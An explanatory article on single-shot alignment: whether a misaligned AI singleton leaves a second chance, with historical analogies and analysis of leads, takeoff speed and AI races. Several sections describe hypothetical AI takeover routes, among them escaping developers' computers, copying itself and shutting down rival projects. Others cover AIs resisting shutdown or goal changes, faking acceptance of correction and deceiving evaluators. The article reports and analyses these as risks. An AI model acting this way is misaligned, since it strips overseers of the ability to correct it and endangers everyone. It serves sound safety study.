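# Single-shot alignment: whether a misaligned singleton leaves a second chance, what alignment costs, and how that sets racing against safety

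## The argument and the terms it needs

Single-shot alignment is a problem in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns the first AI system powerful enough to take control of the world. If that system has goals its makers did not intend, people may no longer be able to fix the mistake. The makers would therefore have to get the goals right on the first attempt, which is a reason to take their time. But a developer in a race is short of time, and a careful developer may lose to a careless one. How strong this argument is depends on several claims that are easy to confuse, and on a few terms that writers do not always use in the same sense.

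### Terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Stockfish, the leading chess program, plays better than any human, but it isn't an AGI because it can only play chess. A single system that could both design a bridge and argue a lawsuit would be much closer. Leading AI companies say this kind of generality is their goal, according to *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) 2025 introduction to the extinction risk from AI.

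A superintelligence goes well past that level. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Game-playing programs show such a margin in a narrow domain. According to MIRI, AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and was far better than any human player three days later. A superintelligence would have a comparable margin in science, persuasion and military planning. Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the institute that later became MIRI, thought that most people picture something much weaker, like an Einstein who is brilliant at mathematics but helpless elsewhere. On his scale, which runs from the amoeba to the human, the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny.

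The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship is the clearest example. Other possible examples are a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth, because they would be possible rivals. The definition does not imply that a singleton is bad, and Bostrom expects a good one to solve problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent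 powers may be unable to solve.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for its holder to disempower everyone else. If one company's AI could disable every other country's weapons and data centres in an afternoon, the company would have this advantage whether or not it acted (or the AI would have it, if the AI no longer obeyed the company). A singleton exists only once somebody has used the advantage and secured the position. A holder might never form one, because it might choose not to act or might wait until others have caught up. Bostrom writes that a "decisive lead" gained through a technological breakthrough could become permanent if the leading agency used its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends.

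Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or people in general, intend. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory does what its owner asked, but he chose the wrong goal, and unsalable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. MIRI calls choosing a suitable goal "outer alignment" and getting any chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". It regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem with present training methods. It draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans who pursue rough stand-ins for that, such as sweet and fatty food, and who kept pursuing them after junk food had made them a poor guide.

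### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill is as useful for a pointless goal as for an admirable one. Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds on which all humans occupy one tiny circle, and says that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. His example of an insect-like alien that finds hard exoskeletons attractive suggests why a clever system might not replace a poor goal. With advanced enough technology, the alien could re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin, but it would first have to want to, and it would judge the change by its existing tastes. The thesis only concerns which goals are possible, and a particular method of training might make some goals far more common than others.

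The thesis matters here because the argument repeatedly returns to a comparison between an aligned AGI and an "arbitrarily valued" one, built as fast as possible with no effort to give it particular goals. If the thesis is right, giving an AGI good goals is a separate piece of work, which a developer in a hurry can leave out. If good goals came with intelligence instead, the fastest AGI to build would also be safe, and alignment would take no extra work.

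### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI will become a singleton, or will create one.
2. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it.
3. What developers learn beforehand, from weaker systems, may not be enough to align it.
4. An aligned AGI takes longer to build than an arbitrarily valued one.
5. Rival developers compete to be first.

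The conclusion is that each month a developer spends on safety raises both the chance that its own system will be aligned and the chance that a rival will overtake it.

None of these five premises requires misalignment to be probable. MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, but someone who thinks that figure is far too high could still accept all five. The conclusion requires only that the risk be large enough to justify a month's work.

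Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, but this gives premise 1 less support than it might seem to. He cites the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and multinational bodies, and a world republic that took centuries to assemble would satisfy his prediction. Premise 1 makes the narrower claim that one AI, or whoever controls it, will pull far ahead of everyone else. It therefore depends on whether any one system would gain decisive power in a world with governments, competing companies and their AI systems. If none would, a misaligned AI might still do great harm, but others would remain to resist it and repair the damage.

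Two reasons support premise 2, one about the system itself and one about the world around it. MIRI explains that a system pursuing a goal will treat an attempt to replace that goal as an obstacle, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. It will also treat shutdown as an obstacle, even without a survival instinct, since almost any goal is more likely to be reached if the system keeps running. Bostrom observes that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it or invade it. People emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and the success of other societies encourages reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it has no neighbours. Whether these two reasons suffice depends on whether a failed alignment could be reversed. That question is a sensible place to start, because if the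 answer is yes, the rest of the argument loses much of its urgency.

Premise 3 concerns a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Here, that means running an AI that could take over if it chose to. Engineers usually get a new technology to work by watching it fail, and AI developers do the same with today's models. MIRI doubts that this will work for superintelligence, because many of the problems that matter there do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Its own examples give this view only mixed support. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024, a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI worries that observers will find the incompetence reassuring. But researchers can also study a clumsy deceiver without great risk,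 so premise 3 is only that the lessons *may* fall short. Premise 3 therefore depends on how far survivable failures prepare developers for the critical try.

The usual argument for premise 4 is that aligning an advanced AI foreseeably involves extra code and extra testing, and rules out doing everything the fastest way (Yudkowsky 2017, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*). This makes some delay plausible but doesn't settle how long it would be, and a delay of two weeks calls for a very different policy from a delay of two years. One way to test the premise is to estimate how much time alignment would add to building an AGI, though nobody has built one yet. Another is to measure how much safety work has held back existing models so far, which is easier to do but harder to apply to AGI.

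Competition makes delay dangerous. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that if a project pauses to wait for global consensus, someone else will build the system in the meantime. How much this matters depends on the lead, the time between the foremost developer and the next. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months on testing and still finish first, but one with a two-week lead cannot. It also depends on the rival, since the world loses little when one careful developer overtakes another. Checking premise 5 therefore requires working out how a race leads developers to reduce safety work when that work slows them down, a question that was studied with a formal model in 2013. Yet Bostrom counts the prevention of arms races among his main reasons for thinking that a singleton of the right kind would be good.

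Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide what to do, because the conclusion describes a trade-off between two probabilities without establishing which changes faster. It therefore supports neither racing nor waiting as a general rule. The decision depends on when a leading developer should delay and which agreements among developers would ease the trade-off.

### Origins up to 2008

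Wiener's article grew out of a lecture in December 1959, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. After ten to twenty hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener inferred that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that human criticism of a machine may come long after it could make a difference. He thought an off switch was not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener wrote that if people start a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

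The danger in that passage comes from speed. The machine does not have to resist its operators or hold power over them, so Wiener had only part of premise 2. He came closer to premise 3 in his remarks on push-button war. Nobody could train a machine for such a war on real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before the machine had enough experience. Its designers would have to rely on war games, and if the rules of the game misstated what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival.

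The mechanism most often cited for premise 1 comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, date the article to 1965 and quote its best-known passage. It says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition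 that contains most of what later writers mean by the alignment problem.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gives a general reason why a single failure could be final. It defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Societies learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods through repeated experience, but they cannot learn from existential catastrophes in this way and have to rely on foresight. Bostrom counts the first detonation of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it because people have to decide using the estimates they have at the time. His list of possible catastrophes also includes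 a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

*Existential Risks* gave the reason for getting things right in advance, and the note on the singleton, which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, explained why a world under one authority has no outside source of correction. Yudkowsky then explained how competent people might make the fatal mistake without wanting to, in a draft of August 2006 that became the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Few people would knowingly press a button that caused a global catastrophe, but they might well press one if they were confident that it did something else. Researchers could keep adding working algorithms until the result was intelligent, without deeply understanding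 how the parts worked together, and believe on equally weak grounds that it would be friendly. Yudkowsky adds that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as the builders are aware that they don't know how.

Yudkowsky's model of justified confidence is the civil engineer, who can say that her bridge will carry at least thirty tons because she chose a design she understands and left a margin of safety. She does not have to predict how much an arbitrary structure will bear. He thought that the early researchers who expected layered networks of artificial neurons to be intelligent were closer to the alchemist, who had a recipe for turning lead into gold but could not explain why it would do that rather than turn gold into lead. He returned to the problem of the first try in statements in 2022 and 2026.

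## Judging whether a failed alignment could be reversed

People can usually repair an engineering mistake if they notice it, can still reach the machine and have time to fix it. According to premise 2, a misaligned singleton would permanently remove at least one of these conditions.

### How the second chance disappears

Suppose a company builds an AI to make scientific discoveries, but training leaves it with the slightly different goal of getting high scores from the people who review its papers. While the AI is weak, the company can notice that its papers are persuasive but wrong, and retrain it. The AI would get more high scores if it avoided retraining, but it can do little to avoid it except behave well whenever it expects somebody to check.

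A more capable version could copy itself to computers that the company does not control. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, describes a misaligned superintelligence that escapes its developers' computers and spreads across the internet, after which nobody can unplug it. His description appears in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The company could still retrain or delete the original, but the copies would keep the old goal. An escape might still fall well short of a takeover. Adler mentions that the writer Timothy B. Lee also expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and do significant damage, but doubts that it would cause extinction.

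The escaped copies have a reason to go further, because people could still build another AI. According to Adler's summary of the book, people would get in a superintelligence's way by using up resources it needs and by possibly training a rival. A rival with a different goal would compete for the same computers and energy, so the AI does better if it shuts down or takes over other AI projects. It also has a reason to control the weapons, power stations and communications that people might use to attack the machines it runs on. An AI that had done all this would be a singleton, and its makers might know exactly what was wrong with its goal but be unable to correct it.

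Wanting high review scores is reason enough for the AI to take every step, so it does not have to hate anyone. The fault lasts because the faulty system gains influence over its own repair. Human genetic engineering could go wrong in a similar way. If a programme accidentally produced a generation of brilliant but unusually aggressive people, they would vote, rise to high office and help to run the programme, and they might well prefer children who resembled them.

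### Which failures are final

An alignment failure can end in extinction, in a permanent loss of control, or in a flawed outcome that people can still repair. Extinction is final because nobody is left to try again. Losing control permanently also rules out a second try, even if everyone survives. An AI might keep people healthy and entertained for a million years but never let them change its goals or build a replacement. If an AI instead gives a government bad economic advice and causes a recession, the damage can be repaired as long as officials can still switch it off and hire economists.

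A commenter on Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay about the first try at artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that only some alignment failures are existential. A system that schemes to seize power would leave no second chance, but people could survive the damage from one that games its tests or applies its training clumsily in new situations. On this view, the chance of recovering from a failed alignment depends largely on how likely the failure is to produce scheming.

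That usefully corrects the idea that any misalignment means doom, but a failure can be final even without scheming. Another commenter points out that an AI-designed virus could wipe out humanity even if the AI then failed to keep itself running. There would be no second chance, even though there would be no singleton. Yudkowsky accepts that people can imagine errors with superintelligence that would not be severe, and says his claim is about the severe ones.

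His own standard for success is low. In his "List of Lethalities" of June 2022, he writes that he would settle for an AGI that could carry out some hugely powerful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anybody survives. The comfortable captivity described above would therefore count as a success, even though people could never correct the mistake.

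### The first critical try

The "List of Lethalities" is the best-known statement of the problem. It argues that developers must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of capability. An AI has reached this level if, for instance, it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try at this level, even though developers can learn from weaker systems first. He expects that if people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, they would work out within a century which ideas worked.

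He argues that AI developers have both a single attempt and a deadline. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. Either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but need them to work after it. In online material for the book, which a commenter reproduces under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of the whole country. The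 trial reveals little, because Bob has no army to intimidate parliament with, and the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the job.

Part of this argument is true by definition. If "after" means the time when a takeover would succeed, nobody can undo a takeover that happens after. The definition doesn't guarantee that any AI will ever reach that point, or that alignment which worked before it will fail afterwards. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to be lethal. His doubt is about how much developers can learn in advance. Even if the change is gradual, serious mistakes may still become permanent after some point, and people may not recognise that point when it arrives.

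### Viking 1, the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky supports the argument with three historical cases, each countering a different reason for thinking that a project has more than one try.

The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for about six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could visit it, but its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have fixed the antenna. The engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a means of correction makes an inaccessible machine easier to repair but doesn't make it accessible. If a fault disables the means of correction, the machine is as hard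 to repair as it would have been without one.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space. Yudkowsky uses this loss to argue that testing and experience can make a new project much safer and still miss the one condition that destroys it.

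Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line as an example of a failure that could not be reversed. France began building these fortifications in 1929 but left a gap at the forested Ardennes. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than they expected, and France fell. Yudkowsky argues that France could learn from losing a battle, but could not lose the war and then go back to 1929 to build a longer wall. This is his reply to an imagined optimist who says that France had many tries because a war contains many battles. Similarly, a shoe company can test dozens of designs but can go bankrupt only once.

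Several commenters thought that this account misrepresents the line. One of them, relying on the military historian Bret Devereaux and a historians' forum, says the French built it to force the German army to concentrate in one direction, not simply to keep Germany out. They hoped to fight a single decisive battle there, preferably in Belgium, and avoid another war of attrition along the whole border. The line achieved this, but the French lost the battle, and they had underestimated how much Germany wanted. The commenter adds that France suffered fewer than half as many casualties in the Second World War as in the First. Another commenter stresses German innovation. Troops landed by glider on the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael, which he counts as the hardest part of the line, and destroyed its bunkers with a new portable explosive.

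Both corrections leave intact the claim that France could not refight the campaign, as the first commenter himself says, but they change the lesson. If the French deliberately staked the war on one great battle, then having only one try was partly their choice, and a different strategy might have given them more. France's defeat was also less final than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests. Allied armies liberated the country in 1944, but only because powerful states elsewhere had survived and were willing to fight for it, and a world under a misaligned singleton would have no such allies.

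The space probes were not final failures for humanity either. NASA could pay for another mission, as Adler points out, and Yudkowsky agrees that only the people who had staked their careers on the Mars Observer had a single try. The three cases still illustrate how correction fails. One commenter compares them using control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Viking 1's engineers knew about the fault but lost their only means of acting on it. On the Mars Observer, no sensor detected the leak, so nobody knew to correct it. The French could see the Germans coming and move troops, but misjudged the speed of both armies. A fast and secretive AI could cause all three problems together.

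### Why irreversible does not mean likely

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that the phrase "first critical try" makes some risks sound more alarming than they are. He gives the example of a person who sips from a new bottle of water. This is a critical try, because the person could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. He also describes a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. Nobody could learn from the failure if the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, but this is no reason to cancel it if the evidence shows that such an eruption is extremely unlikely.

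Every existential risk is irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot show that AI is unusually dangerous. It does make failure worse, so people should want stronger evidence of safety before they go ahead. They still need separate evidence about how likely failure is. Carlsmith accepts that failure may be reasonably likely in AI alignment, and says that much of the worry is about whether developers can learn enough in safer conditions first.

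A commenter on *Irretrievability* asks whether the phrase adds anything. If it only means that extinction is permanent, he argues, it applies to every extinction risk and is redundant. The best reply is that some extinction risks allow more than one attempt to prevent them. An approaching asteroid may be one of these. If a first mission fails to deflect it and years remain, engineers can study the failure and launch another. The number of tries depends on how fast they can work before the deadline. But a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived.

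Launching a superintelligence is like the shield, because the launch is itself the test and could make another test impossible. Several teams trying to deflect an asteroid give humanity several chances, since only one has to succeed, but if several teams are building superintelligence, one team's failure may be enough for disaster.

### Whether the AI also gets only one try

A commenter raises the serious objection that if a hard task usually fails the first time, an AI's first attempt to take over the world should usually fail too. The AI could not rehearse a real takeover, just as NASA could not rehearse eleven months of leakage. If people caught it, they might shut it down and search every similar system, so its failure could give them a second chance, contrary to the argument that they will not have one.

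One answer is that the AI would be so capable that it would find a takeover easy even with only one attempt, as an adult would find it easy to beat a baby in a single game of chess. The commenter replies that a player can work out a chess game in advance, whereas many of the ways human society reacts are poorly understood. The first AI to attempt a takeover might be superhuman in many ways and still misjudge how people would respond. This seems right for an AI only slightly ahead of human experts, but less convincing for one that far exceeds them in every field. An AI that can wait has a reason to delay its attempt until it is that capable.

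Waiting has risks for the AI too. A commenter on the 2025 book suggests that an AI might act with only a ten per cent chance of success if it expected more powerful AIs to arrive soon and spoil its chances. People would probably survive such an attempt, though a takeover can fail and still kill everyone. But a failed attempt may harm the AI less than a failed alignment would harm people. If nobody notices the failure, the AI can try something else, and copies that have already escaped can try again even after people notice. One commenter guesses that an AI might get between ten and a thousand tries.

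The symmetry therefore weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it. A failed takeover gives people a second chance only if they detect it, understand what it was and prevent similar systems from repeating it. The commenter who raised the objection worries that they might not. A company could treat an early attempt as a cybersecurity problem, fix the security hole and leave the system's goals unchanged.

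### Whether a system that accepts correction restores the second chance

An obvious remedy is to build an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals, a property researchers call corrigibility. If the AI has this property, people can fix mistakes in its other goals. The company in the earlier example could discover that its AI's only goal was high review scores, retrain it and carry on.

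Corrigibility helps most when it fails independently of other safeguards. Suppose there is a ten per cent chance that the AI's goals are wrong, and a ten per cent chance that it does not truly accept correction. If these faults are unrelated, the chance of both is one per cent. If the same flaw in training causes both, the chance is still ten per cent, and corrigibility has added no protection. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. One reason to expect some connection is that a wrong goal would give the AI a motive to fake its acceptance of correction.

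The Viking 1 case applies most closely here. The AI's makers could still repair a fault in its goals, but not if it also stopped accepting correction. An update could introduce that problem by changing the goal successfully but making the AI less willing to accept the next change. Adler sees the same difficulty with a plan to detect misalignment early and shut the system down before it escapes, because the plan itself must work on the first try that matters. He says he is torn, since it ought to be possible to add some robustness this way, but he wouldn't want to bet on it when the stakes are so high.

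Yudkowsky compares such remedies to an aircraft's wings, which counteract its weight without removing it. The comparison is fair, but it is more hopeful than he intends, since aircraft do stay up when engineers understand their wings well enough. A useful safeguard has to work even when the AI stops cooperating. Separate monitoring or methods for reading the AI's internal reasoning might do this. One commenter hopes that such methods could turn a critical failure into a regular one by catching it early. That would give people a second chance only if they acted on the warning, and another commenter replies that the company would carry on anyway, because otherwise a competitor would catch up.

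### Several critical tries in a row

Getting the first critical try right may not be enough. Carlsmith notes that developers who align one AI capable of taking over might then build a more powerful one, and that people may not know when a critical try is happening. He also distinguishes four ways AIs could gain decisive power, some involving several systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects a series of critical tries because each generation of AI would help build the next. An aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor.

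If the tries are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each one. With ten tries and a 95% chance of success on each, the overall chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per try, it is about 90%.

| Success at each try | After 2 tries | After 5 tries | After 10 tries | After 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
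| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Kokotajlo makes a similar calculation with more pessimistic numbers. He would give a project about a two-thirds chance of getting a single critical try right if the only other problem were the usual optimism of the people running it. With two such tries, the chance of at least one failure rises to 56%.

These results assume that the tries are independent, which they probably are not. If every try depended on the same question, such as whether a particular training method works, success at the first would make success at the rest more likely. In the extreme case, ten tries at 95% would all succeed or all fail, and the overall chance would stay at 95%. The tries could also become harder as the systems become more capable, which would push the overall chance below the figures in the table.

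Practice could also make success more likely, but it matters how quickly. A commenter notes that if people keep trying forever, the chance of failure on the nth try must fall faster than 1/n, or a failure will eventually happen. Suppose the first try has a 5% chance of failure. If the risk falls to a half, a third and then a quarter of that on the following tries, and continues in this pattern, the chance of surviving ten tries is about 86%. After a thousand tries it is about 69%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves with each try, the chance of survival levels off at about 90%.

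The series need not go on forever. Kokotajlo expects it to end when some generation finds a method that reliably aligns all its successors. Yudkowsky also thinks that beyond some level of superintelligence, an AI can easily align the next one. He would even count a less capable system as a victory if it could keep the world stable and was wise enough to notice that it could not yet align its successor. Such a system would not build a successor, which would spare people another critical try.

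## Judging whether any one system would gain decisive power

A misaligned AI can make a mistake permanent only if it is strong enough to overcome everyone who would correct it. According to premise 1, some AI will become that strong. Whether a single AI could overcome them alone depends largely on how far ahead of its rivals it is when AI progress is fastest.

### How a lead compares with the length of the takeoff

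In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. He argues that the leading project's chance of becoming a singleton depends on how long its lead is compared with the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

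Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed. Suppose also, for illustration, that a takeoff makes an AI 1,000 times as capable and that its capability grows by the same percentage each month.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Two months away from starting | More than 1,000 times |
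| Eighteen months | Fifteen months in | About 3.2 times |
| Ten years | Nine years and nine months in | About 1.2 times |

The leader always finishes three months before its rival, but the rival's ability to defend itself in those three months depends heavily on how long a takeoff lasts. After a one-month takeoff, the leader has a superintelligence and the rival does not yet have a human-level AI, so the leader could shut down the rival's project before its takeoff begins. After a ten-year takeoff, the rival's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, and the rival has had almost ten years to use it to strengthen its defences.

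The eighteen-month case is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a threefold advantage would be decisive. The outcome also depends on when the progress comes. If most of it came in the last two months, a rival three months behind would have made less than half of the progress by the time the leader finished. A long takeoff with a very fast final stretch could therefore favour the leader almost as much as a short one.

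### Why being first might not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the view that a state should race to AGI out of self-interest, and question whether the first developer would gain a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that gives its owner power over anyone even one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the owner might instead need a wide gap, such as having an AI at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. If so, winning the race by a little is worth less than racers expect, which weakens their reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

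A wide gap may be necessary partly because armies need equipment as well as intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that a country was unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. A superb drone design is of little military use until factories have built many drones. The leader would also have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these detection methods even if a superintelligence used them.

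These obstacles seem serious for an AI slightly better than human experts. They are harder to assess for a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about how it might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country, but it isn't evidence that they would fail. A takeover might not involve a conventional war, since an AI could use a virus or persuade people to give it control.

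Rivals could also catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner (2025), who point out that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so it is harder to push the frontier forward than to reach it. A follower can train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to customers, a technique called distillation. A state could steal the leader's model. Security experts use a five-level scale on which a company at the highest level can withstand priority operations by the best-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they could reach level four or five within a few months.

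A state that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues see two reasons it might not. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack by China or the United States on the other would be extremely dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI improving very rapidly.

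Most of these obstacles would hinder a company or a government more than they would hinder a misaligned AI. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they work towards the same outcome. If a foreign government stole a misaligned model, it would also get the model's goals, and the same agent would be running in two countries. The theft would reduce the company's advantage over the government but might increase the AI's advantage over both. Bombing a data centre would not affect copies that had already escaped.

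Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one, could turn a small lead into a huge one. They answer that a decisive advantage requires a person or group to keep control of the AI, and that such rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a strong argument against racing, because a state gains nothing from an AI it cannot control. But it is no reason to worry less about single-shot alignment, where the danger is that the AI itself will hold the advantage.

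### How large leads are today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

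The best models are so close that their order is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 scores 158 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a week earlier in April 2026, scores 156. The uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points, so Claude might be the better model.

Gaps are larger among developers further behind the leaders. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

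These leads would matter little in a ten-year takeoff, but even seven weeks would be enough in a one-month takeoff. They might also be a poor guide to future leads. The index mostly covers released models, and a company could keep a much better one for its own research. Researchers still move between leading companies and countries, and many strong models have open weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both would be unlikely in a real race to AGI. If companies became more secretive, their rivals would have fewer ways to catch up other than theft.

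AI progress has already sped up once without producing longer leads. According to Epoch AI, the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's figures also show the top score rising by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these models. But Google overtook OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model in March 2025. Faster progress does not favour the leader if everyone can soon use whatever caused it, but it would favour the leader much more if the cause were a powerful AI system for doing research that the leader kept to itself.

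### How AI research by AI could widen a small lead

If AI progress speeds up, a lead can become more valuable without getting any longer. Suppose the leader's AI takes twelve months to double in capability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind. At the start, the leader's AI is about 1.1 times as capable as the rival's. After three doublings it is twice as capable, and just over two months later, after five doublings, it is about five times as capable. If every doubling had taken twelve months, the leader's AI would have stayed about 1.2 times as capable throughout.

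Progress could not speed up like this forever, but a short period of it might be enough to make a small lead decisive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how close AI is to such a period. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI would keep speeding up progress even without more researchers or computing power. This would happen through a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms further.

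Their calculation can be put in terms of doublings. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that they need half the computing power for the same result, the AI gains about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. The past record suggests that research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if the extra 4.5 points make the AI useful enough to roughly double research effort. In the paper's terms, with x as the proportional gain in research effort per index point, the condition is:

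1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

The 1 is the return to research effort, and the 6.5 measures how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. Each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

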